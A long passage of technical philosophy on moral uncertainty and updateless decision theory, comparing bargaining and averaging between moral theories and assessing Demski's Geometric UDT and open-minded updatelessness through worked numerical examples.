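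The disagreement point is harder to justify. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so nothing actually happens when they fail to agree, and the theorist has to decide what would. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. Each theory might get the lowest value that any option gives it. A lottery might instead pick one theory to decide, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's credence in it. Or the agent might do nothing.

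If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, it seems best to look for that result only among efficient options. An option is efficient if no alternative is better according to one theory without being worse according to another. If inefficient options counted, a grant-maker's choice among three good applications might change because somebody submitted a fourth, for pointless experiments on rats.

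In Gustafsson's case, the worst result for either theory among the efficient policies is 2.8. Always going down gives each theory 1.2 more than that, and an even lottery between the two partisan policies gives each only 0.9 more, so the bargainers agree always to go down. If they instead bargain over the single act after the paper has come out, there are two options, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. The Nash solution is then a lottery in which each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence. She would go up with a probability of 60%, whichever theory the paper supports. In advance, this is worth 3.64 on both theories, less than the 4 from always going down. Bargaining over the policy therefore avoids the failure that bargaining over acts shares with My Favourite Theory.

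The disagreement point also affects how well the model resists swamping. Suppose we have 99% credence in a theory on which option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 0, and 1% credence in a theory on which these values are reversed. If disagreement is worth 0 on both theories, the solution is a lottery that gives option 1 a probability of 99%. But if disagreement is worth −1,000 on the favoured theory and still 0 on the other, the solution is option 2 for certain, because the favoured theory's representative has so much to lose if bargaining fails that she gives up option 1 entirely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the approach resists swamping somewhat better than averaging does, but isn't immune to it.

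### How much to put on the table

Their main objection to bargaining is the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny has two unrelated decisions to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She finds utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. According to utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than supporting homeless people. According to common-sense morality, killing is much worse and supporting homeless people is slightly better. Each cell of the table gives the value on utilitarianism first, then the value on common-sense morality.

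| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the representatives negotiate about both decisions together, they agree to let the two die and to spend the money on extinction risk. Each concedes the issue that matters less to her, and the result is worth 9 on both theories. If they negotiate about one decision at a time, they have nothing to trade, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on both theories.

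Ideally, Jenny's moral theories would bargain over every choice she will ever make at once, but nobody could carry out a negotiation that large. She has to divide her life into smaller decisions. No way of dividing it is better justified than the others, and the bargaining model's results depend on which one she chooses. Averaging doesn't have this problem as long as the theories treat the issues as separate, because she can then add up the values for each issue independently.

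Another objection is that bargaining may support compromise for the wrong reason. James wants to divide a sum between poverty relief and animal welfare, which rival theories rank in opposite ways, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Under averaging, he should give everything to one cause unless the two tie. Under bargaining from the worst result for each theory, he should split the money in proportion to his credences, as many people would want to. But on this model the split is no better than tossing a coin weighted by those credences and giving the whole sum to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

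A 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, in which the agent scales the theories so that their values have equal spread. The published version (2024) leaves open which of the two is better.

### Giving each theory its own share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, model the negotiation on a market. Each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. She can spend her share as she likes, and trades only if she gains. The disagreement point is no longer arbitrary, because without an agreement each representative spends her own share.

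In their main example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. If she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, she splits the money 60 to 40, since the theories' representatives have nothing to offer each other. If each theory values a dollar spent on its own cause five times as much as a dollar spent on the other, and we measure both theories' values on one scale, averaging those values by credence would send the whole fortune to deworming.

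Trade becomes important when the theories' favourite causes work against each other. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should pay for fertility treatment so that more happy people exist, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people and she should pay for contraception. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the values on the two theories are

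10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each representative spends her half on her favourite cause, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both pay for malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on both. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

Many moral choices don't involve anything divisible. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. The winner decides, but the representatives may make contracts before the draw. This produces a strange result when there is no contract to make. A person who is 90% confident that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would push him with a probability of 10%. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to take the act that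 the lottery is most likely to select, which here is not pushing. This is more palatable, but when the theories have nothing to trade, it amounts to doing whatever is most likely to be right. That is one of the rules that fail in Gustafsson's case if the agent makes her decisions separately.

They answer the problem of small worlds by saying that an agent should negotiate over all the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should negotiate over both, and she then gets the result worth 9 on both theories. No human can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so Jenny needn't try. This is a reasonable rule for people, although it means that what Jenny ought to do depends partly on how much she can keep in mind at once. An updateless agent, however, does choose a complete plan, so its theories should bargain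 over everything, including what to do in worlds that turn out not to exist.

### Before or after the evidence

In 2014 Dai imagined a deal between Tom, a total utilitarian, and Eve, an egoist. Both think the universe is equally likely to support an unimaginably large amount of computation or only about 10^120 operations. Because resources could do vastly more good in the larger universe, Tom is willing to promise Eve his whole fortune of $1 million if the universe turns out to be small, in return for $100,000 from her if it turns out to be large. Eve is happy to accept. Dai pointed out that the delegates in a single person's moral parliament would make the same kind of deal.

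In an invented example, a world contains either 1,000 units of resources or 10, with equal probability. An agent has equal credence in two moral theories. On theory A, value is the total number of units devoted to A's ends, and on theory B, it is the share of the available resources devoted to B's ends. If the agent splits the resources equally between A's and B's ends in both cases, the expected value is 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 5 = 252.5 units on theory A and a share of 0.5 on theory B.

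| Agreement | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Split both worlds equally | 252.5 | 0.5 |
| A gets 60% of the large world and none of the small one | 300 | 0.7 |
| A gets 75.25% of the large world and none of the small one | 376.25 | about 0.62 |

The small world hardly matters on theory A, but on theory B it matters just as much as the large one. A's representative can therefore trade her half of the small world for an extra tenth of the large one, losing 2.5 expected units and gaining 50. Both sides gain from any agreement that gives A nothing in the small world and between 50.5% and 100% of the large one. The last row of the table is the Nash solution if equal splits are the disagreement point.

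If the representatives wait until they know which world exists, they can't make this trade. In the small world, each unit A gains takes a tenth of the world from B, and they split the resources evenly, with five units each. They would also split the large world evenly, with 500 units each. So bargaining after the evidence produces the first row, which is worse on both theories than the second or the third. This is the problem of small worlds again, except that Jenny's two decisions were both real, whereas here only one world exists.

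An agent that averages at a fixed exchange rate doesn't need to bargain in advance. Suppose it treats giving B a whole world as worth 100 units for A. It will give A the large world, which is worth 1,000 units to A, and give B the small world, which is worth only 10 to A. It makes the same choices before or after learning which world exists, because its expected utility is a sum with a separate term for each world. An agent that maximizes the Nash product can't work out what to do in one world without considering the other, because the product multiplies the two theories' expected gains, and each gain depends on both worlds.

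The Nash solution does imply an exchange rate, which is the ratio of the two gains. In the last row of the table, A gains 123.75 units and B gains a share of 0.12375, so a whole world for B counts for as much as 1,000 units for A. If the agent bargains only after learning that the world is small, the rate is 10 units. Keeping to the earlier bargain therefore means keeping the earlier exchange rate, which is what Gustafsson required of anyone who averages.

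Averaging can raise the same question. If the agent starts without an exchange rate and sets one by comparing how much is at stake on each theory, the rate depends on whether she does this before or after learning how large the world is. In a 2019 online discussion, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai said that a version of his question also arises for expected choiceworthiness. He called it "a central open problem" and noted that the bargaining paper by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt didn't address it.

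### A deal that nobody made

Suppose the agent has never thought about any of this, and learns that it lives in the small world. If its theories had bargained beforehand, A would now get nothing. The agent must decide whether to act as if they had bargained.

The argument for honouring the deal is that splitting every world equally is a worse policy on both theories. An agent that does so gets 252.5 and 0.5 when it could have had 300 and 0.7. Dai defended such trades on similar grounds, arguing that a person who doesn't let her theories trade will probably end up choosing one option when another is better according to all of them. An updateless agent also doesn't need an actual agreement. It pays Omega without having promised to, and it could give the small world to B for the same reason.

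But the analogy with counterfactual mugging is imperfect. Refusing Omega on tails reduces what the agent gets on heads, whereas here nobody in the large world checks what the agent would do in the small one. The agent could take 60% of the large world for A and also keep half of the small one, which would be worth 302.5 on theory A and 0.45 on theory B. The only objection to this policy is that B's representative would never have accepted it. Being updateless therefore doesn't by itself commit an agent to the deal. The agent must also believe that it should give its theories the terms they would have negotiated. This is a claim about fairness between theories, and someone could accept or reject it whatever she thinks about Omega.

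It is also odd for theory A to lose all its influence because of a fact about physics. In Gustafsson's case, the news was evidence about which theory is true. Here, the size of the world is not evidence against A, so the agent finds A as credible as before, yet it now acts as though A were false. Dai reported that he still seemed to care about the resources going to waste in our universe, even when he pretended to be certain that it was small. His explanation was that either he had no moral parliament at the time or its delegates weren't clever enough to make the deal. Another possibility is that people who give weight to a moral theory want it to guide them in the world they actually live in.

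Another problem is deciding how early the theories should bargain. Dai's deal relies on what people believed about cosmology some years earlier. If the theories bargained before the agent knew any physics, its prior would presumably include worlds far larger than any that physicists take seriously, perhaps infinite ones. A theory that values total resources would then trade away its influence in every ordinary world for a little more control over the largest, and it would have no influence on anything the agent ever does. Gustafsson's complaint about resolute choice applies fully here, because the outcome depends entirely on which moment has authority and nobody has a good reason for picking one.

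Dai remained unsure whether to follow the updateless reasoning. He knew of no specific argument against it, but he found its conclusion counterintuitive and thought UDT might be wrong in general. He also said that nobody knew what UDT's mathematics implied for human beings. The problem made him more sceptical of moral parliaments, though he thought other ways of handling moral uncertainty might face it too. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he acknowledged that a total utilitarian may not accept the argument.

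The argument is more persuasive for a person who still doesn't know how large the world is. She can make the bargain now, when representatives of both theories would welcome it, without having to reconstruct what an earlier self would have agreed to. She still has to choose a disagreement point. If it is an equal split, both theories gain from the bargain. If it is nothing for either theory, the Nash solution gives A all of the large world and B all of the small one, and B's expected share is 0.5, no more than it would have had without a deal.

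## Does Geometric UDT solve the problem?

A rule that settles moral uncertainty by bargaining needs a disagreement point, and moral theories don't supply one. A machine that is trying to learn people's values has a natural candidate. If bargaining between its value hypotheses doesn't produce a policy, it can update on the evidence and act on the result, as an ordinary learner would. In November 2025, Demski proposed *Geometric UDT*, which uses this idea to stop nosy hypotheses from making an updateless machine ignore what people value.

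### How the rule works

The agent first divides its prior into value hypotheses, H_1, H_2 and so on. It then works out π_b, the policy that an updateful agent with the same prior would follow, and treats this as the disagreement point. Finally, it compares every available policy π with π_b on each hypothesis separately, and chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains:

Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)]

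Here E(u | H_i, π) is the expected utility of following π if hypothesis i is correct. The agent does all this before it observes anything and then keeps to the chosen policy, so it is still updateless. The formula is the Nash bargaining solution with equal bargaining weights, which Demski says he picked mostly out of habit. A second formula in *Geometric UDT* uses the prior probabilities as weights:

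Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)]^P(H_i)

Geometric UDT takes its name from Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", an approach to choice that multiplies values where the usual theory adds them. A gain close to zero pulls the product towards zero, so the agent can't easily make up for neglecting one hypothesis by doing very well on another.

Both formulas need an extra condition. In the first version of puppies and rainbows, where neither hypothesis is nosy, the updateful machine makes whatever people value, which is worth 100 on the rainbow hypothesis and 90 on the puppy hypothesis. The *reverse policy*, which makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, is worth nothing on either. Its "gains" over the updateful machine are −100 and −90, and their product is 9,000, while the other three policies all have a product of 0. A machine that followed the plain formula literally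 would therefore choose the reverse policy.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed the general problem that two losses multiply to a positive number. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an explanation of Garrabrant's ideas, gives the usual remedy of discarding any option that is a loss for one of the parties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model does the same. Demski evidently intends this condition, since he says each hypothesis gets at least as much expected utility as it would from an updateful machine. With the condition added, the machine in the first version follows the evidence.

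### The nosy case

In the second version, each hypothesis counts outcomes in both worlds equally. The updateful machine still makes what people value in each world, so the disagreement point is again worth 100 and 90.

| Policy | Gain if people value rainbows | Gain if people value puppies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 − 100 = 100 | 0 − 90 = −90 | Discarded |
| Always make puppies | 0 − 100 = −100 | 180 − 90 = 90 | Discarded |
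| Follow the evidence | 0 | 0 | Product of 0 |
| Reverse policy | 0 | 0 | Product of 0 |

The machine no longer makes rainbows everywhere, because that would be 90 worse than the disagreement point on the puppy hypothesis. But no policy does better than the disagreement point on both hypotheses, since any policy that gains on one loses on the other. Following the evidence therefore ties with giving people the opposite of what they value and with making half rainbows and half puppies in both worlds. A designer who wants the machine to follow the evidence has to add a tie-breaker, such as staying with the disagreement point unless something is better.

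The tie disappears if the hypotheses are slightly less nosy. With a cross-world weight of λ = 0.9, the reverse policy is worth 90 on the rainbow hypothesis and 81 on the puppy hypothesis, so the machine rejects it. More generally, suppose the machine gives a share a of rainbow-world to puppies and a share b of puppy-world to rainbows. The rainbow hypothesis gains only if λb > a, and the puppy hypothesis gains only if λa > b. Both conditions can't hold if λ is below 1, so the machine follows conclusive evidence whatever its prior. Under ordinary UDT, a machine that started out 99% confident in rainbows would ignore conclusive evidence for puppies at a λ of only 1%. Geometric UDT is a clear improvement for anyone who wants the machine to follow the evidence in that case.

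Geometric UDT also depends less on how we compare units of utility across hypotheses. As with any Nash bargain, rescaling one hypothesis's utilities doesn't change the rule's decisions. A 12% increase in the puppy hypothesis's unit made ordinary UDT switch from rainbows to puppies, but the same increase has no effect on Geometric UDT.

Units can still matter through the disagreement point when the evidence is inconclusive. In the example of the witness who is right 80% of the time, multiplying the rainbow utilities by ten made the machine choose rainbows whatever the witness said. If that policy is the disagreement point, every other policy does worse under the rainbow hypothesis, so bargaining produces no gain under the puppy hypothesis.

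Demski mentions *Thompson sampling* as an alternative disagreement point. The agent updates, picks a hypothesis at random according to its new credences, and acts on it. After hearing "puppies", the machine makes puppies 80% of the time, whatever the units. In the original units, this is worth 68 on the rainbow hypothesis and 61.2 on the puppy hypothesis. Always following the witness is worth 80 and 72, and the bargainers agree to do that. Combining Geometric UDT with this disagreement point requires no intertheoretic comparison, but it also prevents a hypothesis that really does have more at stake from getting more influence for that reason.

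### When both hypotheses can gain

Bargaining helps more when each world is better at producing what the other hypothesis values. Suppose both hypotheses are fully nosy. Rainbow-world can yield 100 units of rainbow value or 300 of puppy value, and puppy-world can yield 90 of puppy value or 270 of rainbow value.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 100 | 90 |
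| Always make rainbows | 100 + 270 = 370 | 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 300 + 90 = 390 |
| Reverse policy | 270 | 300 |

The reverse policy gains 170 on one hypothesis and 210 on the other, for a product of 35,700, and no way of dividing either world's resources gives a higher product. The case is like a prisoner's dilemma between worlds. In each world, the machine best serves local values by making what people there want, whatever it would do in the other world, but doing this in both worlds is worse on both hypotheses than the reverse policy. An updateful machine might escape the dilemma without bargaining if it treated its choice in one world as evidence of a matching choice in the other. The reverse policy would then be the disagreement point, and no policy would improve on it for both hypotheses.

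In puppy-world, people value puppies and the machine knows it, yet it fills their universe with rainbows. All 300 units of puppy value are in rainbow-world, which doesn't exist. The rule guarantees these people at least as much expected utility as an updateful machine would provide, but it doesn't guarantee them any puppies. Anyone who thought rainbows in puppy-world were a catastrophe in the earlier example has the same reason to object here, because the resulting universe is the same.

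A defender can reply, as cousin_it did about making rainbows everywhere, that people with fully nosy values prefer this outcome.

Compromise options have a similar effect. In the earlier nosy example, making kittens everywhere is better on both hypotheses than following the evidence, so Geometric UDT does this, as ordinary UDT does. The rule lets the machine disregard what it has learned about people's values when doing so is no worse on any hypothesis.

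At even odds, ordinary UDT also chooses the reverse policy in the trading case, where that policy has an expected utility of 285. The two rules choose different policies if the machine starts out 90% confident that people value rainbows.

| Rule | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Ordinary UDT | 370 | 0 | 333 |
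| Geometric UDT, plain | 270 | 300 | 273 |
| Geometric UDT, weighted | 316 | 162 | 300.6 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere. The plain formula still chooses the reverse policy, giving a 10% hypothesis the same bargaining power as a 90% one. The weighted formula makes rainbows in puppy-world, while in rainbow-world it uses 46% of resources for rainbows and the rest for puppies. With 99% initial confidence in rainbows, the puppy hypothesis gets about 97, only slightly above its guaranteed 90.

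Demski points out that the prior already affects what each hypothesis gets at the disagreement point, so the weights are an additional adjustment. In this example, though, the evidence is conclusive and the updateful machine acts the same way whatever its prior, so without the weights the prior would make no difference. This seems a good reason to prefer the weighted formula, at least for someone who thinks an improbable hypothesis should get less than a probable one.

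### The fair prior

According to *Geometric UDT*, the chosen policy also maximises expected utility, but under a different prior from the agent's own. Demski calls the agent's prior "honest" and the other "fair". The claim relies on *complete class theorems*, which connect averaging to *Pareto-optimal* policies, those that are efficient in the sense used for bargaining between theories.

Demski, writing as abramdemski, proved a basic version in 2018 for finitely many worlds and actions. We can apply the same reasoning to hypotheses by drawing each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities on each hypothesis. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, the attainable points form a convex region. No attainable point improves on a Pareto-optimal one, so with two hypotheses we can draw a straight line through that point with the attainable region on one side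 and all points that would be improvements on the other. The slope of the line gives a weight for each hypothesis. Scaled to add up to one, the weights work like probabilities, and the Pareto-optimal policy has the highest expected utility under them.

The theorem holds only if the agent can choose randomly. In one of abramdemski's examples, an agent has three actions, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. Neither of the other actions is better than the first in both worlds, but the first doesn't maximize expected utility under any prior, because one of the others always has an expected utility of at least 5.5. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between those two, it gets an expected utility of 5.5 in each world, so the first action is no longer Pareto-optimal.

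In the trading case, the reverse policy is best under any prior that gives rainbows a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so an honest prior of one half is already fair. If the honest prior is 90%, the weighted formula corresponds to a fair prior of 75%. In the original nosy case, where the worlds are equally suited to both products, the fair prior is 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. Under this prior, all four policies have the same expected utility of 1,800/19, or about 94.7.

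This tie means the fair prior can't replace the bargaining. An ordinary UDT agent with a prior of exactly 9/19 would be indifferent between making rainbows everywhere and following the evidence. The bargaining protects the puppy hypothesis by discarding policies that are worse than the disagreement point.

Some results about machines that serve several people explain why the tie is unavoidable. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, begin from John Harsanyi's theorem that if the people share a prior, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. This fails if their beliefs differ, because they can then all expect to gain from betting on their disagreements. As abramdemski explains, they bet with their influence over the machine, so the weights shift by Bayes' rule towards whoever predicted the observations best.

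Hypotheses that aren't nosy resemble people with different beliefs. Each counts only what happens in the world where it is true, so conclusive evidence for one world shifts all the weight to that world's hypothesis, which is value learning. Fully nosy hypotheses count both worlds equally, like people who share a prior, so their weights stay fixed. If the two worlds also offer the same options, the best thing to make is the same in both. Making whichever thing the evidence favors can then be optimal only if the weights make rainbows and puppies exactly equally good.

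The fair prior depends on what each world can produce and on the units of each hypothesis. Neither is evidence about people, so the fair prior isn't a belief about what they value, either. This is a problem for anyone whose reason for following UDT is that its followers don't want to rewrite themselves. By the honest prior, Geometric UDT has an expected utility of 95 in the original nosy case, and ordinary UDT has 100. A Geometric UDT agent that judged changes to itself by its honest prior would therefore turn itself into an ordinary UDT agent. It could avoid this by also bargaining over whether to rewrite itself, since the change would be a loss on the puppy hypothesis.

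Garrabrant's own theory has a related complication, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* illustrates with a married couple deciding where to live. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, which suits the husband. If they might instead move to San Francisco, which he likes even more, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, to be fair to the wife. But if San Francisco falls through and they compare Boston and Atlanta again, they will prefer Boston. Garrabrant accepts that such preferences violate the independence axiom, a standard requirement of expected utility theory that an unrelated possibility should not reverse a preference. Demski says that his proposal, unlike Garrabrant's, meets the standard requirements. An agent that bargains once over a complete policy has already chosen Atlanta as its fallback, and keeps that choice if San Francisco falls through.

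### Better by your true values?

Demski's main defence of the rule is that "you know Geometric UDT is better according to your true values, whatever they are". This is true in comparison with an updateful machine if "better" includes "at least as good". In the trading case, people get 270 or 300 where an updateful machine would give them 100 or 90, and in the original nosy case they get the same from both. The guarantee covers only hypotheses in the machine's prior, and it applies to averages, so people can still be unlucky if the evidence misleads the machine.

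The claim is false if the comparison is with ordinary UDT. If people's true values are nosy and favour rainbows, ordinary UDT gives them 200 in the original case and Geometric UDT gives them 100. The other half of the theorem that abramdemski proved is that any policy that maximises expected utility under a prior with no zero probabilities is Pareto-optimal. Any departure from ordinary UDT's policy that does better on one hypothesis therefore does worse on another.

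In his reply to cousin_it, Demski also argued that if value learning works well, Geometric UDT is a good approximation to maximising people's true values. This is plausible if their values aren't nosy, since the machine then gives them the full 100 or 90. If their values are fully nosy, it achieves only half of what is possible, 100 out of 200 or 90 out of 180. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one would give up some expected utility to ensure that every hypothesis gets at least what an updateful machine would give it. A designer has little reason to do so if she is confident in her honest prior, but much more if she suspects it is badly wrong.

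### Hypotheses that block the bargain

Demski acknowledges that the rule works badly if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Suppose we add two fully nosy hypotheses to the trading case, one on which music is good and one on which it is equally bad. Any policy that changes the overall amount of music is a loss on one of them, so the machine discards it. The reverse policy for puppies and rainbows is still available, but its gains are now 170, 210, 0 and 0, so their product is 0. Staying at the disagreement point also gives a product of 0. The machine is therefore indifferent between the two, even though the reverse policy is much better on two hypotheses and no worse on the others.

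A commenter on *Geometric UDT* asked whether a single conflicting pair therefore makes the method fail, and Demski agreed that it seemed to. Weighting by probability doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Two opposed hypotheses would cause the failure even if each had a probability of one in a billion.

A single hypothesis that isn't nosy can cause the fault, even without opposites, if the machine can find out for certain when that hypothesis is correct. The updateful policy then already gives that hypothesis the best possible result, so its gain, and therefore the product, is zero under every permitted policy. Such hypotheses should be common, since many human preferences seem not to be nosy.

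A simple repair for both cases is to take the product only over hypotheses that can gain under some permitted policy. The machine can randomize between policies that help different hypotheses, so some mixture helps them all. The product for that mixture is positive, and the machine chooses the reverse policy again.

Hypotheses that are only nearly opposed are harder to set aside, because they can gain a little. Suppose one policy gives two ordinary hypotheses gains of 170 and 210 and two nearly opposed ones gains of 1 each. A second policy halves the large gains and triples the small ones. The second policy's plain product is 2.25 times the first's, so the machine chooses it and gives up half of the main benefit. The weighted formula handles this better. If the ordinary hypotheses have a probability of 49% each and the others 1% each, the second policy's weighted product is only about half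 the first's.

Neither repair is enough if the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite. Then nothing improves on the updateful policy for anyone, and the agent loses the usual benefits of updatelessness. For example, it won't pay Omega if it gives any credence to a hypothesis on which having money is exactly as bad as it is good on another. Demski expects such priors to be common with machine learning techniques.

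He suggests that the policy might only need to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition", a set of hypotheses chosen so that it very probably includes human values. This would restore the gains from bargaining, but the designers would have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and the coalition couldn't contain an exact opposite for each of its members. If human values were left out, the guarantee wouldn't cover them. For much the same reason, Demski objected to giving nosy hypotheses zero probability, although hypotheses left out of the coalition could still influence the disagreement point.

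### Who gets a seat at the table

The rule's results also depend on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. In the trading case at even odds, suppose we list the rainbow hypothesis three times, each with a third of its probability. The plain formula then multiplies by the rainbow gain three times. It gives 10% of rainbow-world to rainbows, and the values become 280 and 270 instead of 270 and 300, although the agent's beliefs haven't changed.

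The weighted formula corrects this, because the copies' exponents add up to the original 1/2. Only the comparison between policies matters, and doubling a gain multiplies the product by 2^P(H_i), whether the gain was 0.1 or 100. Gains below 1 therefore don't make the formula favour less probable hypotheses. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* had worried that they would, since a number below 1 gets larger when raised to a low power.

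Demski claims only that the weights make the rule less sensitive to how the prior is divided, and some divisions still change what the agent does. If we treat the whole prior as one hypothesis, there is no bargaining between hypotheses. The agent maximises its overall expected utility, as an ordinary UDT agent does, and makes rainbows everywhere in the original nosy case.

At the other extreme, if we treat every possible world as a separate hypothesis, the agent in counterfactual mugging refuses to pay, however large the prize on heads, because paying is a loss on tails. But if each hypothesis is about values and includes both outcomes of the coin toss, paying is better on average under any hypothesis that values money, so the agent pays.

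To keep the benefits of UDT while protecting each value hypothesis, a designer therefore has to separate uncertainty about values from uncertainty about ordinary facts, and apply bargaining only between the value hypotheses. The separation is easy with a coin toss, but harder in a case like the dead man's will, where an ordinary fact determines what the executor ought to value.

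## Should an updateless agent revise its prior?

Geometric UDT keeps the agent's prior and changes how the agent chooses a policy. The alternative is to let the agent change its prior. A bad prior does more harm to an updateless agent than to a Bayesian, because evidence gradually corrects the Bayesian's starting beliefs.

Demski believes that everything in *Geometric UDT* about uncertain values has an equivalent in terms of uncertainty about which prior is correct.

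### Values restated as priors

Probability is interchangeable with how much an agent cares about a world, just as it is with the scale of a moral theory. Suppose a woman gives each side of Omega's coin a probability of one half, but a dollar in the heads world matters to her only 0.5% as much as a dollar in the tails world. She won't pay Omega, because the prize counts for 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.005 = 25 and the payment for 0.5 × 100 = 50. Her sister cares equally about both worlds but gives heads a probability of 1/201. She refuses too, because the prize counts for about 49.75 and the payment for about 99.5, which is the same ratio. The sisters would make the same choice about any bet on the coin. If one of them doesn't know how much to care about the heads world, she could equally well say that she doesn't know which prior to use.

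We can always translate a disagreement about priors into one about values. Let P be a prior that gives every world some probability, and P_i a rival prior. Then

Σ P_i(w) · U(w, π) = Σ P(w) · u_i(w, π), where u_i(w, π) = [P_i(w) / P(w)] · U(w, π).

Translating values into priors is harder. Probabilities are never negative, so changing a world's probability cannot turn a preference for rainbows in that world into a preference for puppies. We therefore need Carr's pairs of a theory and a world. The puppy hypothesis becomes a prior that gives all its probability to pairs in which people value puppies, and the machine is unsure whether this prior or its rainbow counterpart is correct.

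The restatement can mislead because it makes caring look like believing. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 90% and it rains on only half of those days, something is wrong with her beliefs. No similar evidence could show that a person cares too little about the heads world. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values. It would, as far as choices go. But two men may both carry umbrellas, one because he hates getting wet and the other because he expects rain, and only the second has made a claim about the weather.

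The average of two priors is also a prior, so under UDT an agent that is unsure which of the two is correct acts exactly as if it were sure of the average. Learning which prior is correct differs from learning any other fact only if the agent may change the prior it started with.

### New possibilities

The case for changing a prior is clearest when the prior left something out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider agents that haven't thought of every relevant possibility, like someone who discovers a rule halfway through a board game. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan regardless. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

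Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The first driver moves first and can predict the second driver's policy perfectly. The second driver's utility is 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to keep going whatever he does, and expects him to foresee this and swerve. Instead he keeps going, and she realizes for the first time that he might be a "crazy" predictor, who never swerves whatever he foresees.

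Let c be the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. Under the revised prior, never swerving is worth −10c, since a normal predictor would swerve. Swerving if he keeps going is worth −1, so she swerves if c is above 10%. If she thinks both kinds of predictor deserved equal probability, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves and survives, while a closed-minded driver crashes.

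But suppose c is 5%. A policy of keeping going is then worth −0.5, so she still follows it. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can be certain that the man in front of her, who hasn't swerved, is crazy, and she drives into him anyway. Under the theory, she can think of crazy predictors because he kept going, but she can't count this as evidence that he is one.

It does let agents revise their priors in another way, after reflecting on how to set priors in general, as one of the post's authors later explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. An agent that had given every hypothesis equal weight might decide that simpler ones deserve more. Macé and colleagues don't say which principles are right. They mention a popular rule, "reverse Bayesianism", which preserves the ratios between the old probabilities when a new possibility comes up. Critics object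 that the new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones.

Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. Open-mindedness would remove one obstacle to value learning. A machine that has never considered the puppy hypothesis makes rainbows whatever it observes, but if it can give the hypothesis the probability it should have had, it can then learn from witnesses in the ordinary way. Open-mindedness would not solve the problem of nosy hypotheses. The machine that made rainbows in puppy-world had considered puppies from the start, so it learns of no new possibility from its evidence, and only reflection on its prior could change what it does.

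London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give some reason to welcome such changes. They extend a standard framework for rational choice so that agents can refine their values as well as their beliefs, and they prove a value-of-information theorem for these refinements. They also find that when several parties refine their values, zero-sum games typically become positive-sum.

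But other parties can also exploit an agent that is willing to revise its prior. If c is above 10%, a normal predictor can foresee that the driver will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. He therefore keeps going in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its revised prior. When it can't do both, they favor following that policy.

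This worried the writer who first described *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to commit before the other, often before it has thought enough. He argued in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that if agents revise their priors whenever somebody surprises them, everyone has a motive to adopt alarming strategies early, so that others will take these into account and give way. The authors replied that a driver who had known about crazy predictors all along would have swerved too, so thinking of them late leaves her no worse off. This seems right for the driver, but it is less reassuring for moral arguments, because the other side can choose what to mention. A negotiator might bring up only the principles of fairness that help him, and an agent that was open-minded about its values would end up with a prior biased in his favour.

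### A mugging that never ends

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) went further and questioned whether an agent should keep giving weight to possibilities it knows to be false. Demski imagines that after the agent has paid, Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails.

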